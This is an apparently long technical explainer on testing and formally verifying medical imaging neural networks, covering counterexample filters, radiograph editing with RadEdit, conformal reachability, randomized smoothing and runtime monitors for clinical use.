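Over the whole square, the violations form two triangles in opposite corners. Any set with straight boundaries of this kind that contains both triangles also contains the space between them, including the valid image (0.5, 0.5). The smallest such set covers 98% of the square, so it is nearly useless. Splitting the problem by which pixel is brighter gives two separate triangles. Neither contains an image the blurry camera could take, which proves the property for all valid images.

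The method works very well with few inputs. In one test, Kotha and colleagues computed the states from which a simple controlled system would reach an obstacle ten steps later. Their region was 1.46 times the true size and took 18 seconds to compute, while an earlier method's was about 4,000 times the true size and took 43 seconds. They also bounded the set of inputs that a small network, trained to label some inputs "unfamiliar", would accept as familiar. After they split the input space into four, the bounded region was 1.14 times the true size. This kind of calculation could show whether a detector of valid inputs also accepts inputs that look nothing like its training data.

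The gains were smaller for images. Adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN raised the number of robustness proofs from 149 to 154 out of 200 on four MNIST networks, and from 48 to 54 out of 116 difficult cases on an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons.

Kotha and colleagues expect the method to work best in high dimensions if it computes only a range for each input. For a full radiograph, most of these ranges would probably run from black to white, so the result would not exclude any valid film. Ranges are more useful when the inputs are physical strengths. If INVPROP showed that a kidney network could fail only at cupping strengths between 60 and 75 grey levels, a physicist could compare that range with measurements from the scanner. The network might not fail at every strength in the range, so an engineer would still have to run it on scans with those strengths.

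### Automatic filters

A search can produce thousands of counterexamples, far more than experts can examine, so testers often use a program to discard the invalid ones. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) built this kind of filter from a variational autoencoder (VAE). It scores each image by how probable it is given its compressed version, and images unlike the training data usually get a low score.

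The filter's threshold was the value that best separated the scores of valid images from the scores of images of a different subject (for example, handwritten digits from clothing). Applied to the output of three test generators, the filter rejected 42% of the tests on average. It rejected every image from DeepConcolic, which looks for inputs that switch on chosen neurons. For DLFuzz, which adds faint noise, it rejected 36% to 46% of the digits produced for three of the networks and less than 1% for a fourth.

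However, the rates depend on the filter. With a different generative model, PixelCNN++, Dola and colleagues rejected every one of DLFuzz's digit images.

They also added the VAE's score to the search objective of a third generator, DeepXplore, as a penalty on improbable images. Across four digit networks, this produced about 190 accepted counterexamples instead of 36. However, the same VAE's scores were used both to guide the search and to decide which results to accept, so any weakness in them would affect both steps.

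Riccio and Tonella tested whether people agree with such filters, using judgements from the 220 crowd workers described earlier, who worked in pairs. They tested Dola and colleagues' filter and SelfOracle, another VAE filter, with SelfOracle's threshold meant to reject only one in 10,000 ordinary images. The table gives some of their results. The figures for people leave out images on which the two workers disagreed, and the last column gives the share of valid images that still showed the original object.

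| Generator and subject | Valid: Dola and colleagues' filter | Valid: SelfOracle | Valid: people | Original label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, handwritten digits | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| DeepXplore, house numbers | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad, house numbers | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
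| Sinvad, everyday objects | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |

The filters rejected many digits because of faint noise in the background, which is perfectly black in the training images. People ignored the noise. DeepJanus draws digits as black and white outlines, which look nothing like photographs of house numbers but are often still readable. For everyday objects the filters made the opposite mistake. A VAE trained on very varied photographs can reproduce almost any texture, so both filters accepted every image, including some that people described as showing no real object. (The 60% rests on only ten images, because the workers disagreed about the other ten.)

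The filters matched human judgement with an average accuracy of 78%, which Riccio and Tonella conclude is a good match. A program that accepted every image would have matched about 90% of the time, because people accepted most of them. Of the 95 images that both workers rejected, Dola and colleagues' filter also rejected 40 and SelfOracle rejected 29. These results are from small pictures and crowd workers, but they are a good reason not to let a filter discard counterexamples on its own. A hospital could use a filter's score to decide which images experts examine first.

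### Why a high density can mislead

Dola and colleagues warn, citing earlier work by Nalisnick and others, that an image can be invalid even if a generative model gives it a high probability density. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, can give photographs of house numbers a higher density than images like those it was trained on. Dola and colleagues chose their datasets to avoid this problem.

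As with VeriFlow, the images with the highest density need not be typical. Suppose a model treats the 3,072 numbers in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, after rescaling, as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The logarithm of the density is then a constant minus half the sum of their squares. For a typical image this sum is about 3,072. Halving the contrast halves every number and reduces the sum to about 768, which makes the density about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher. Pictures of house numbers tend to be smoother and less varied than pictures of animals, which may similarly raise their density in a trained model.

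A washed-out radiograph could therefore score higher than a good one. A filter can reject densities that are too high as well as too low, and in the simple model this would easily catch the washed-out image. It would still miss a typical image whose pixels had been shuffled, because shuffling doesn't change the density in this model.

### Editing real radiographs

A tester can also start from a real film and change only one thing. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) does this with a diffusion model trained on about 490,000 chest films and their text descriptions. One test concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, so a network may learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. The best test for this is a film with a drain and no collapse, but the real test set had only 16 such films.

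RadEdit makes more of them by removing the collapse from films that show both. Earlier editing methods that relied on a text prompt alone often removed the drain too, because the two occur together in the training data. RadEdit uses two masks:

1. The program stores a series of increasingly noisy versions of the original film.
2. Starting from the noisiest, the diffusion model removes the noise step by step. Inside the *edit mask*, which covers the collapse, the program pushes the result strongly towards the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process".
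3. After each step, the program restores the stored version inside the *keep mask*, which covers the drain.
4. The diffusion model can adjust the rest of the film without a prompt, so that no seam appears at the edge of the edit.

Another program then compares the change in the image with the change in its description and discards poor matches. About 630 films remained. In a second test, the researchers removed signs of COVID-19 from films but kept features that showed which hospital system each film came from. They ran each test on a network with a suspected bias and on a comparison network with more suitable training data.

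| Network | Accuracy on real films | Accuracy on edited films |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, suspected bias | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, comparison | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19, suspected bias | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, comparison | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The comparison networks are meant to show that the edits themselves didn't cause the drops in performance. If the edits had left the collapse visible or covered the films with artefacts, both networks should have done poorly. This is fairly convincing for the large drops, but it can't validate an individual film. All the edited films are negative, so a network that always output "no" would score 100% on them. An artefact could also affect only one of the networks. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that poor edits can cause a drop in performance and that the program that discards bad edits may itself be biased. The main text reports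 no test in which radiologists judged the edited films.

In a third test, they edited pacemakers into X-rays of healthy lungs and measured how well networks outlined the lungs. The overlap with the correct outline fell from 97.4% to 85.0% for a network trained mostly on healthy people, and from 95.5% to 87.3% for one trained on more varied patients. Since both fell considerably, some of the drop may come from the editing.

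RadEdit doesn't search for failures automatically, so a person has to suspect that the drain affects the network's prediction and supply the masks. If a network fails the test, its developers can collect more X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung.

### A loop of search and review

Search, filtering and expert judgement can be combined in a loop:

1. **Search.** Look for an input in S that violates the property. If the time runs out, stop and report how thorough the search was.
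2. **Filter.** Run the network again on the saved image file to confirm the violation. Use an automatic filter to decide which counterexamples experts should see first.
3. **Review.** Ask experts whether the input is valid and, separately, what the right answer is.
4. **Record or refine.** If the input is valid and the network is wrong, record a failure. If the input is invalid, write a constraint that excludes it and others like it. If the input is valid but the right answer has changed, correct the postcondition. If the experts disagree, record the case as disputed.
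5. **Check and repeat.** Test any new constraint on real films that played no part in writing it, then return to step 1.

Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a similar loop for systems such as automatic transmissions. They train a neural network to imitate the system, use tools including DNNF to find a counterexample, and run it in a simulator of the actual system. If it is spurious, they remove it from the set of inputs and search again. They can automate the whole loop because the simulator can check every counterexample. For radiographs, people have to check the counterexamples, and they have to exclude more than one image at a time.

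Suppose a patient's collapsed lung has re-expanded but the drain is still in place. Radiologists agree that the lung is no longer collapsed. The imaginary network gives the patient's film a score of 0.3 for a collapsed lung, and it reports one only when the score is above 0.5. At first, S contains every film in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in the patient's film by at most 0.02.

In the first round, PGD finds a film with a score of 0.9. The filter accepts it, and the radiologists notice nothing odd. But a physicist subtracts the original and finds a fine pattern of alternating light and dark pixels that the detector could not produce. The team adds a constraint that the changes at neighbouring pixels must be almost equal, so the change in brightness can vary only gradually across the film. This also excludes ordinary noise. Excluding it is acceptable in a search for failures,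 but a proof under this constraint would not cover ordinary noise.

In the second round, PGD finds a film that is slightly brighter on one side, with a score of 0.6. The physicist has measured larger differences on this machine, and the radiologists call the film usable and see no collapse, so the team records a failure.

The engineer then uses an editing program to move the drain. The score rises to 0.8 when the drain's tip is low in the chest. One reviewer objects that drains don't belong there, and the team proposes a constraint that the tip must lie in the upper half of the lung. Before adopting it, they check 200 set-aside real films that show drains, and in 6 of them the tip is lower. The team drops the constraint and sends the edited film back for review.

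### How constraints can hide real failures

The proposed constraint would have excluded only 3% of films with drains, but people write constraints in response to failures, so the network is likely to fail on many of the films they exclude. Suppose a network fails on 100 of 10,000 valid films. A constraint that excludes 100 valid films, 50 of them failures, removes 1% of the valid films but nearly halves the measured failure rate.

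Films set aside in advance guard against this only if they include enough of the relevant kind. If the hospital had set aside 50 films with drains instead of 200, there would have been a 22% chance that none showed a low tip. The set should therefore include extra films of rare conditions, unusual devices and past failures. Somebody should also run the network on every film that a new constraint excludes. If the network fails on those films more often than on others, the constraint needs a better justification than the counterexample that prompted it.

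Reviewers can make the same mistake when they judge individual films. If they know that the network was wrong, they may look for a reason to call the film unrealistic, especially if they helped to develop the network. A blinded review hides the network's answer and mixes the counterexamples with untouched films and with altered films that the network read correctly.

The mixture also helps in interpreting the rejections. Suppose reviewers reject 15 of 20 counterexamples. If they also reject 14 of 20 altered films that the network read correctly, the editing is generally poor. If they reject only 2 of the 20, the search has probably found artefacts that mislead the network. If they reject many untouched films, their idea of a valid film is too narrow.

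The films set aside lose their value if the team keeps adjusting a constraint until all of them pass. After 20 rounds, the constraints may fit those 200 films and still exclude many of the next 200. The team should therefore keep a second set that nobody examines until the constraints are final.

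## What guarantees are possible for full-size medical networks?

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists, and an exact proof is usually infeasible for a full-size medical network. Stuart and Duggirala's verifier took up to 83 hours on kidney scans shrunk to 32,768 voxels, and a chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels is eight times that size. Researchers have therefore developed weaker guarantees, which hold with a stated probability and take minutes to compute.

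### Why exact proofs stall on segmentation

A classifier makes one decision per image, but a segmentation network makes one per pixel. For a film of 512 by 512 pixels, a verifier has to bound 262,144 decisions, which would take about three days at one second each.

The neurons inside the network are a bigger problem. A U-Net often begins by computing 64 filtered copies of the image, which for this film means 16.8 million ReLUs in the first layer alone. Suppose 1% of these ReLUs could be on or off, depending on which of the permitted changes is made to the film. A star set then gains about 168,000 weights, each with a pattern the size of the layer. Storing these patterns in full would take about 11 terabytes, and many more layers follow.

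*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) tested α,β-CROWN and NNV on three segmentation networks with 5 to 15 million parameters, two of them medical. Both tools ran out of memory on a machine with 512 gigabytes. The paper attributes the failures to the strength of the perturbations as well as the size of the networks, so exact proofs may still be possible for much smaller perturbations.

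*FMitF*, a project poster by Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024), claims the first formal verification of medical image segmentation, including multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional MRI scans. If so, it came before Stuart and Duggirala's work on kidneys. The poster gives no image sizes, running times or numbers of proofs.

### Why guarantees for single pixels don't add up

Suppose a hospital accepts a small risk. For each pixel, it has a guarantee that a random perturbation of the image changes the label with a probability of at most 0.001. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 labels. The *union bound* limits the probability that at least one of them changes to the sum of the separate limits:

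65,536 × 0.001 ≈ 65.5

No probability exceeds 1, so this bound is useless. If each label changes with a probability of 0.001, the probability that at least one changes could be as low as 0.001, when the same perturbations change every label, or almost 1, when the labels change independently. Neighbouring pixels usually change together, but the separate guarantees contain no information about this dependence.

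Reducing the sum to 0.001 would require a limit of about 0.000000015 for each pixel. By the calculation below, that would take more than 600 million runs of the network.

### One score for the whole image

Hashemi and colleagues avoid the sum by giving each perturbed image a single score. They use *conformal inference*, which turns a calibration sample into a bound that holds with a stated probability for a new draw from the same distribution. Suppose a network computes one number per pixel, positive for lung and negative for background. The basic method has four steps:

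1. Choose a set of perturbed versions of one film and a distribution over them. Draw a few thousand, run the network on each, and record the average output cₖ for every pixel k and the largest distance τₖ from that average.
2. Draw m fresh perturbed films from the distribution for calibration. Give each one the score R, which is the largest value of |yₖ − cₖ| / τₖ over all pixels, where yₖ is the network's output at pixel k.
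3. Sort the scores and take one near the top, such as the second-largest, as the threshold T.
4. Define the output set as all outputs in which every pixel lies between cₖ − Tτₖ and cₖ + Tτₖ.

For example, suppose a two-pixel film has average outputs of 2 and −0.5, with largest distances of 0.4 and 0.6. A perturbed film with outputs of 2.3 and −0.2 is 0.3 from each average. Dividing by the largest distances gives 0.75 and 0.5, so the film's score is 0.75. If T is 1.1, the first pixel's range is 1.56 to 2.44 and the second's is −1.16 to 0.16.

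The first pixel is robust because its whole range is positive, so its label stays "lung". The second is unknown because its range includes both positive and negative values. A pixel is non-robust if its whole range has the opposite sign to the original output. The *robustness value* is the percentage of pixels that are robust.

A film's score is at most T exactly when all its pixels are within their ranges, so one probability covers the whole film and the union bound is no longer necessary.

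Hashemi and colleagues define a robust pixel as one that keeps its label under every perturbation in the set. Their method gives a weaker guarantee, because the output set may miss the outputs of some rare perturbations.

### How many samples does the guarantee need?

Suppose the output set should cover at least 99.9% of perturbed films. The threshold T depends on the calibration sample, so an unlucky sample could make it too low. If T is the second-largest score, it is too low only when at most one of the m calibration films comes from the highest-scoring 0.1% of the distribution.

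On average, L = 0.001m films come from there. The probability of drawing none is about e^(−L), and the probability of drawing exactly one is about L·e^(−L). For 99.9% confidence that the sample isn't unlucky, we need

(1 + L)e^(−L) = 0.001

The solution is L ≈ 9.23, so m is about 9,230. Tumlin and colleagues report the same number for the probabilistic mode of NNV3.

With 99.9% confidence, the calibration sample produces an output set that covers at least 99.9% of new draws. Raising the coverage to 99.99% takes ten times as many samples, but raising the confidence to 99.99% takes only about 11,760 samples.

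Using the largest score as the threshold would require just 6,905 samples, but a single extreme film would then determine the width of every range. (The 59 scans for measuring cupping came from the same calculation, with 95% coverage, 95% confidence and the largest value.)

Checking a single yes-or-no requirement doesn't take an output set. If an engineer draws 6,905 perturbed scans and the network's estimate of the kidney's volume never changes by more than 5%, she has the same two-level guarantee for that requirement. The output set is more useful for questions about many pixels or questions that come up later.

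The 99.9% confidence also assumes that nobody picks the best of several results. If developers try ten versions of the method on the same calibration sample and keep the one with the smallest output set, the guaranteed confidence falls to 99%.

### From a surrogate network to a clipping block

The basic method often gives ranges that are too wide, because one of the 262,144 pixels will often go well beyond the distances recorded in step 1. If the worst pixel goes 50% further, T may be 1.5, which makes every pixel's range 50% wider.

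The group's earlier solution, in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues), trains a *surrogate*, a small network or linear model that imitates the large network on the perturbed images. A verifier can compute a set that contains all the surrogate's outputs. Conformal inference then only has to bound the difference between the surrogate's outputs and the large network's, and enlarging the surrogate's set by this bound gives an output set for the large network. A poor surrogate makes the set larger but doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the bound is calculated from the surrogate's errors on the calibration sample.

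Hashemi and colleagues later replaced the small network with a *clipping block*. They form the convex hull of the outputs from step 1, which is the set of all weighted averages of those outputs. The clipping block moves any output outside the hull to the nearest point in it. The surrogate is now the large network followed by this block, so its outputs always lie in the hull and nobody has to train or verify a second network.

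For a single pixel, the hull is a range. If the outputs from step 1 run from 1.6 to 2.4 and a new film gives 2.5, the block returns 2.4 and the error is 0.1. The calibration sample shows how large such errors tend to be.

Finding the nearest point is too slow when each output has hundreds of thousands of numbers, so the program compresses the outputs first. It repeatedly finds the direction in which they vary most and removes that variation. It counts anything lost in the compression as part of the error, so the guarantee still holds. Hashemi and colleagues measure distance by the largest difference in any one number, because the version with straight-line distance ran out of memory on retinal scans.

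In principle, the hull can also record which pixels change together. But this doesn't affect the robustness value, because the last step handles each pixel separately. Any improvement in that value must come from a smaller margin, which now depends on the errors instead of the full spread of the outputs.

Tumlin and colleagues describe the version with a trained surrogate, as does NNV's *Conformal Prediction Setup*. They tested it on three of the 72 properties in a benchmark for TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in photographs. NNV3 returned "unsat" for all three, in 111 to 132 seconds each. In this mode, NNV3 isn't a sound verifier, because it can return "unsat" even if a rare counterexample exists. For medical images, Tumlin and colleagues refer to the group's earlier results.

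### Results on lung X-rays and retinal scans

Hashemi and colleagues tested the clipping block on two medical U-Nets. One outlines the lungs on chest X-rays, and the other processes images from OCTA-500, a dataset of scans showing the blood vessels of the retina.

| | Lung X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 512 × 512 | 304 × 304 |
| Pixels to label | 262,144 | 92,416 |
| Network parameters | 14.8 million | 5.5 million |
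| Change to the whole image | L2 ball | L∞ ball |
| Pixels darkened in the published examples | 2,621 or 15,726 | 924 or 5,544 |
| Calibration samples | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Coverage and confidence | 99.9% and 99.7% | 99.9% and 99.7% |
| Average running time | 5.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes |

Both networks are a realistic size, and the exact tools failed on them. The running time depends mainly on the number of samples and how long the network takes to process an image, and hardly at all on how many pixels can change.

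The robustness values are harder to assess because Hashemi and colleagues published them only as curves, averaged over 200 test images. Confidence is 99.7% per image, so if the calibration samples are independent, the chance that all 200 output sets reach 99.9% coverage is only about 55%. Any sets that fall short probably do so only slightly.

In a test on one street photograph with a third network, the ranges were on average about 1.9 times as wide as those observed in a million random perturbations. Only about three perturbations in a million gave outputs outside the set, although the guarantee allows 1,000. Some of the pixels the method labels "unknown" may therefore be stable in practice. There is no equivalent test for the medical networks.

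The perturbations also don't resemble any that an X-ray machine produces. The darkening test picks random pixels brighter than 150 on a scale of 0 to 255 and darkens each one independently, in the extreme case to black. The strength is set to 5/255, but the description is unclear about whether this is the amount of darkening or the brightness that remains. Either way, the test produces scattered dark specks. The method only needs to sample images and run the network on them, so it could equally use bias fields, cupping or patient motion drawn from a simulator.

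A robustness value can be high even when the network's output changes seriously. If a lesion covers 50 pixels of a lung X-ray and the network stops marking it under some perturbations, the value can still be 99.98%. The value is also based on agreement with the network's own original labels, so a network that misses the lesion every time can score 100%. For lesions, a hospital should calculate the value separately over the pixels that a radiologist has marked.

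### What the probability refers to

The 99.9% is a share of the perturbations of one film, drawn from a distribution the user chose, not a share of patients. Each new patient's film needs its own calibration sample. At 5.6 minutes per film, this might be practical in a hospital. A guarantee about patients would require a sample of randomly chosen patients.

In one demonstration, Hashemi and colleagues used a 60-layer network with 784 inputs, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. They guaranteed that the network's output would fall inside the output set for 99.99% of draws, and it fell outside for only 13 of a million new draws. But random pixel values practically always produce static, so the network could behave in any way on recognisable digits without affecting the guarantee.

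An attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random. Within an L2 ball of radius 0.5, an attacker could brighten a 5-by-5-pixel patch by 0.1, or 25 grey levels. Random sampling would almost never produce that patch, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Rare failures can matter even without an attacker. Suppose cupping darkens the centre of a CT scan by 0 to 10 units, and the network fails whenever the darkening is between 7.000 and 7.005 units. If the user samples the darkening uniformly from this range, only 0.05% of samples fail, and the output set may include none of them. A scanner that always darkened the centre by 7.002 units would then cause a failure on every scan. When only one strength varies, evenly spaced runs are safer than random ones. With 9,230 evenly spaced runs, the gaps are about 0.001 units wide, so at least four runs would fall in the interval where the network fails.

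The guarantee can extend to a real distribution that differs somewhat from the chosen one. If no perturbation is more than K times as likely in reality as in the sampling, the share outside the output set is at most K times as large in reality as under the sampling distribution. Suppose the user samples losses evenly from 0 to 10, but the scanner's losses are spread evenly between 9 and 10. Then K is 10, and the output set still covers at least 99% of that scanner's losses.

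This doesn't work for independent noise in every pixel. If the real noise on a film of 512 by 512 pixels follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation 10% smaller than the sampled noise, K is about 10^12,000. Conformal reachability is therefore easier to defend for a few physical strengths whose distributions have been measured than for pixel noise.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* offers a guarantee against every change within an L2 ball, including changes chosen by an attacker, but the guarantee applies to a modified version of the network. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extended the method from classification to segmentation. The smoothed model adds random noise to a film many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and gives each pixel its most common label.

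Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every pixel, and the network labels a certain pixel "lung" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The smoothed model's label for that pixel then can't change if the film changes by less than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in L2 distance. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it. The formula works because a change to the film only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and a short shift leaves most of the cloud where it was. In the worst case, the copies labelled "lung" all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the shift is straight towards it. Even then, "lung" keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, at distance r.

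With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, the radius is about 0.17. Nobody knows p exactly, so the program tests whether p exceeds 0.75. If p were at most 0.75, the network would give all n noisy copies the correct label with probability at most 0.75ⁿ. For one pixel and a 0.1% risk of error, 25 unanimous copies are enough. For all 262,144 pixels of a lung X-ray, the union bound raises that number to only 68.

The union bound is practical here because it adds up the risks of a mistaken certificate, and each extra noisy copy reduces that risk by a quarter. In the earlier example, it added up the shares of perturbations that change a label, and reducing the limit on such a share tenfold takes about ten times as many samples.

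The copies won't all give the same label for every pixel, so a practical run needs more than 68 of them. The method abstains where the labels vary too much, which is most likely along the edges of organs. Hashemi and colleagues cite a refinement by Anani and colleagues that can certify a broader label instead. In a kidney scan, it might certify "kidney or tumour" when a pixel could be either.

The noise is a serious drawback for medical images. A standard deviation of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, while the faint lesion described earlier is only 5 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. The network has to find such lesions in the noisy copies and may miss them even if it was trained on noisy films. Less noise would preserve more detail but shrink the certified radius in proportion. A radius of 0.17, spread evenly over a film of 512 by 512 pixels, already allows a change of less than a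 tenth of a grey level per pixel.

| | Conformal reachability | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Model covered | The original network | A majority vote over noisy copies |
| Changes covered | At least 99.9% of draws from a chosen distribution | Every change within an L2 radius |
| Types of change | Anything a program can sample | In the basic version, any small change to pixel values |
| What can go wrong | An unlucky calibration sample, or a rare or deliberate change | An unlucky sample of noise |
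| Runs of the network | Up to about 12,000 to verify one film, but one per film in use | Dozens or hundreds for every film in use |

Hashemi and colleagues report much tighter bounds than existing probabilistic methods, including randomized smoothing. They compared the methods on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, using a network with 66 million parameters. For their own method, they used the basic version without a surrogate and needed only 921 calibration samples because they asked for 99% coverage instead of 99.9%. It took 3.5 minutes on average. But a method that can ignore the worst 1% of random draws should give tighter bounds than one that covers every change in a ball, so the tighter bounds aren't evidence that it would protect a medical network better.

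## How can a result about a specified set support use in a clinic?

A verifier's proof has the form "if the input is in the specified set S, the output meets the requirement". To rely on it for a new patient, a hospital also needs reason to believe that the patient's scan is in S. Sometimes a program can check this for each scan as it arrives. Otherwise the hospital has to estimate how often scans fall outside S.

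### A bound for accepted scans

Suppose a runtime monitor accepts some scans for the network and refers the rest to a radiologist. An accepted scan that violates the property lies either inside or outside S, so

P(violation | accepted) = P(violation inside S | accepted) + P(violation outside S | accepted)

where the bar means "given that the monitor accepted the scan". The proof makes the probability of a violation inside S zero. Violations outside S can't be more common than scans outside S, so

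P(violation | accepted) ≤ P(outside S | accepted)

If the monitor checks membership of S exactly, the bound is zero and no accepted scan can violate the property. If it checks something only related to S, such as the scanner model, some accepted scans may lie outside S. The network may handle many of those correctly, so the true violation rate can be far below the bound.

The bound applies only to the property the verifier proved. If the property is that a small shift in brightness never changes the diagnosis, a bound of 1% means such a shift could change the diagnosis on at most 1% of accepted scans. The bound doesn't limit how often the diagnosis is wrong, which the hospital has to test separately on scans with known diagnoses.

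### Which sets can a program check?

| Definition of S | Check on a new scan | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A range for each pixel | Compare each pixel with its range | Ranges wide enough for all patients also admit static |
| Limits on activations, or an activation pattern | Run the network and read its neurons | Nobody can tell from the limits which patients they exclude |
| The densest region of a flow | Compute the latent point and its norm | Flows for full-size scans are very large |
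| A star set around a stored scan | Solve a linear problem for the weights | Another patient's scan is almost never in the set |
| The images a decoder can produce | Search for latent numbers that reproduce the scan | Noise moves real scans off the decoder's surface |
| Clean images altered by the scanner | None from the scan alone | Nobody has the clean image |

The monitor has to check the same numbers that the proof covers. If the hospital's software shrinks each scan before the network receives it, and the verifier used a pixel range for shrunken scans, the monitor has to check that range after the shrinking.

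A program can also check the metadata that a scanner stores with each image, such as the scanner model, the protocol and the patient's age. This is the easiest check, and the only one available for conditions that the pixels don't show, such as whether the patient is an adult. But metadata can be wrong, and even correct metadata doesn't show that a scan's pixel values lie in S. The hospital would still need evidence that scans from that scanner model and protocol do.

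The last row of the table is the hardest case. Suppose an MRI scan has two pixels, with value 0.5 on the left and 0.4 on the right. It could show a uniform object under a bias field that makes the left pixel 25% brighter, or an object that is brighter on the left. No monitor can distinguish these cases from the two values alone, so none can check that the field changed the brightness by less than, say, 10%.

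A verifier can partly get around this by working backwards from the recorded scan. It divides the scan by every permitted bias field, which gives a set of possible clean images, and tries to prove that the network's answer is the same for all of them. If the real field was within the limit, the true clean image is in this set, so a successful proof shows that the field did not change the answer. The monitor could accept only scans for which the proof succeeds. The remaining risk is that the real field exceeded the limit.

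### Checking a sample of accepted scans

The hospital can estimate that risk with extra measurements, such as the short pre-scan of the coils described earlier. If there is only time to do this for some patients, the hospital can measure the bias field for a random sample of accepted scans.

If 300 independent accepted scans all lie within the limit, the hospital can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of accepted scans lie outside it. If the true share were 1%, the chance of finding none among 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If one of the 300 were outside the limit, the bound would rise to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such scans, all within the limit.

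Repeated scans of the same patient are not independent. If the 300 scans came from 30 patients with ten scans each, and a patient's scans tended to be all inside or all outside the set, they would provide little more evidence than 30 independent scans, for which the bound is 9.5%. The bound also rises if the check misses scans that lie outside the set, from about 1% to 1.25% if it detects only 80% of them.

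The bound holds only for the mixture of scans from which the sample was drawn. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner that soon supplies a fifth of all accepted scans. None of the 300 sampled scans came from it, so all of its scans could lie outside S, and the bound for the whole hospital rises to about 21%. The bound also rises if the hospital opens a transplant clinic and the network starts to receive scans of transplanted kidneys, which surgeons usually place in the pelvis. In both cases, the hospital needs a new sample from the new source.

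### What does the proof add to an ordinary test?

If the hospital can check 300 scans for membership of S, it could perhaps check the network's answers on them instead. If all 300 answers were correct, it could be 95% confident that the network is wrong on at most about 1% of accepted scans. This would bound actual mistakes without requiring a verifier.

For many properties, this ordinary test is the better use of the hospital's time. A proof is worth the effort in three situations. The first is when a program can check membership exactly, because the guarantee then covers every accepted scan, including kinds that a sample of 300 would miss. The second is when the right answer is much harder to obtain than a measurement of the scanner, for instance if it requires a biopsy or years of follow-up. The third is when the hospital wants to know something that no test on patients can show directly,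 such as what the network would have reported without the bias field.

A proof can also save work when developers retrain the network. They have to run the verifier again, but limits on a bias field don't depend on the network, so the measurements remain useful as long as the monitor accepts mostly the same scans. Developers do have to recompute and recheck activation limits.

### Monitors, quality control and referral

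In practice, several checks would work together. A metadata check can reject scans from an unsupported scanner. Quality control, by a technologist or a program, can reject scans that are blurred, cut off or taken from the wrong side. A monitor inside the network can compare the network's activations with the limits used in the proof. None of these checks replaces the others. For example, a sharp film of a patient with an unfamiliar implant will pass quality control.

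Two error rates describe such a system. The *false-accept rate* is the share of scans outside S that it accepts, and the *false-reject rate* is the share of scans inside S that it rejects. The share in the bound differs from both because it also depends on how many scans outside S arrive. In this invented example, a monitor has a false-accept rate of 10% and a false-reject rate of 8%, and an update to the scanner's software pushes more scans outside S.

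| Per 1,000 scans | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Outside S | 50 | 300 |
| Outside S and accepted | 5 | 30 |
| Inside S and accepted | 874 | 644 |
| Rejected | 121 | 326 |
| Share of accepted scans outside S | 0.6% | 4.5% |

The monitor works as well as before, but the bound is almost eight times higher. The number of rejections also rises sharply, which the hospital can see without checking any scans by hand. The hospital should treat such a rise as a reason to stop relying on the old bound.

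The false-accept rate can change because it depends on which kinds of scan fall outside S. The detectors for chest networks described earlier often recognised unrelated images but did no better than chance on films of diseases missing from their training data. A monitor that performs at chance accepts films with an unseen disease as often as ordinary films, so if it rejects 8% of ordinary films, it accepts about 92% of films with the unseen disease.

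With 326 of every 1,000 scans referred to a radiologist, a busy department may be tempted to loosen the monitor's threshold. That would change which scans are accepted, so the hospital would need a new sample. Radiologists also make mistakes, and the referred scans may be harder than average. The safety of the whole service therefore depends on the radiologists' error rate on those scans as well as on the bound for the network.

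### How often does a new scanner matter?

In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured how well networks perform on scans from a manufacturer they weren't trained on. They split each of seven public datasets into two groups by manufacturer, trained a network on each group, and tested it on unseen scans from both, repeating this ten times with different random seeds. Performance was lower on the other group's scans in eleven of the fourteen combinations of dataset and training group.

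They measured performance by the *AUC*, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. On average, the AUC fell by 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-rays and 0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues suggest that the drop was smallest for CT because its settings are more standardised. In the worst case, the AUC of a network trained to detect prostate tumours on Siemens MRI scans fell from 0.791 to 0.505 on scans from other manufacturers.

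Some of that drop may have occurred because the other scans were harder to read. Regrouping the figures to compare both networks on the same scans removes this problem.

| Task | Test scans | AUC, trained on same group | AUC, trained on other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate tumour, MRI | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.657 |
| Prostate tumour, MRI | Other makes | 0.692 | 0.505 |
| Breast cancer stage, MRI | GE | 0.836 | 0.796 |
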